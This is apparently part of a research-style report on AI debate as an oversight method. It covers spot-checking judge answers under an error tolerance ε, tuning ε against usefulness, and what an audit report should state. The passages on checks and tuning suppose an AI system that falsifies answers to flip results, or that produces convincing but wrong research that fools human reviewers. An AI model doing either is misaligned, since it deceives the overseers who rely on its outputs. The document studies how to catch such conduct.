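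If a computation's result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change, checking it takes less work. *How to Avoid Debate* uses this property to replace the second debater with spot checks. To change the result, an AI system has to falsify more than ε of the answers, so each random check has a greater than ε chance of catching it. With ε at 5%, 59 checks are enough to catch it 95% of the time, and with ε at 1%, 299 are. Li and colleagues note that an argument with this property has a fragility ρ of at most about 1/ε. A larger ε therefore means less checking, but fewer arguments can meet the requirement.

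### Setting ε by usefulness

If the measurements leave too wide a range, a company can fall back on Irving's other suggestion, which is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended work, then lower ε slightly. Irving describes this as choosing ε by what is competitive instead of what is safe. He expects developers will have to choose other safety settings the same way if those settings make the system less capable.

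Suppose the system completes 90% of its research tasks with ε at 1%, 80% with ε at 4%, and almost none with ε at 8%. The company chooses 6%, which gives it about as much protection as it can get while the system still does useful work. Subject to the limits of the protocol, Bob can then correct the judge's mistakes as long as they cover no more than 6% of μ. Leaving ε at 1% would give the company less protection and only slightly more completed work.

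But the judge in the audited example errs on about 10% of questions, so an ε of 6% is too low. The tuning would not have revealed this, because the system stopped working at 8% only when its arguments failed with that many answers changed. How many changed answers an argument can withstand depends mainly on how much separate evidence it has. With a judge who errs on 2% of questions, the system might have stopped working at nearly the same point. If better debaters later found arguments with broader support, the company could raise ε further, even though the judge would be no more accurate.

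The company also has to decide what counts as progress. If it counts research results that human reviewers approve, the reviewers' mistakes will affect the tuning too, because a system that produces convincing but wrong results will look useful. Practical tests of the results would be better where they exist, but debate is meant for questions that such tests can't settle.

When ε is high, debate at least tends to fail safely. If an honest Alice can't find an argument that survives, her claim loses, and the company can treat the claim as "not established" instead of "false". Buhl and colleagues expect something similar from the debate protocol they have in mind. They say it will give no answer to questions where small changes could reverse the result. The protocol would then be safe but useless on those questions.

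Tuning is most informative when e is also measured. In this example, the system works with ε up to about 6%, but the audited upper limit on e is 15.4%, so the company knows how large a gap it has to close. It can try to close it with better judges, with arguments that depend on more evidence, or by restricting the system to questions that people get wrong less often.

### What to report

A reader can't check an error bound from the final percentage alone, so the report should also list the conditions that nobody has tested. One is how debate with human judges responds to small changes in its inputs. AISI wants experiments with people on this question and says it knows of no earlier work on it.

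| Item | What to state | Entry for the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Where the questions came from and which debaters produced them | 400 questions from the current debaters, one from each randomly chosen debate |
| Judge | Expertise, time, tools and the rule for combining answers | One judge, ten minutes per question, transcript only |
| Reference | Who answered, what they saw, and how often they were wrong | Specialist team with the underlying data, wrong on 4 of 100 seed questions |
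| Shared-error assumption | How often judge and reference are assumed to be wrong together, and the evidence | No assumption at first; the audit found 2 shared mistakes in 200 agreements, if the adjudicators were right |
| Range | The range from the estimates, then the limit with sampling error | 8% to 16%, at most 25.5%; after the audit, about 9.9%, at most 15.4% |
| Untested conditions | Changes that could raise the error rate | Other judges, further training of the debaters, small changes to the debate's inputs, mistakes that the adjudicators share |
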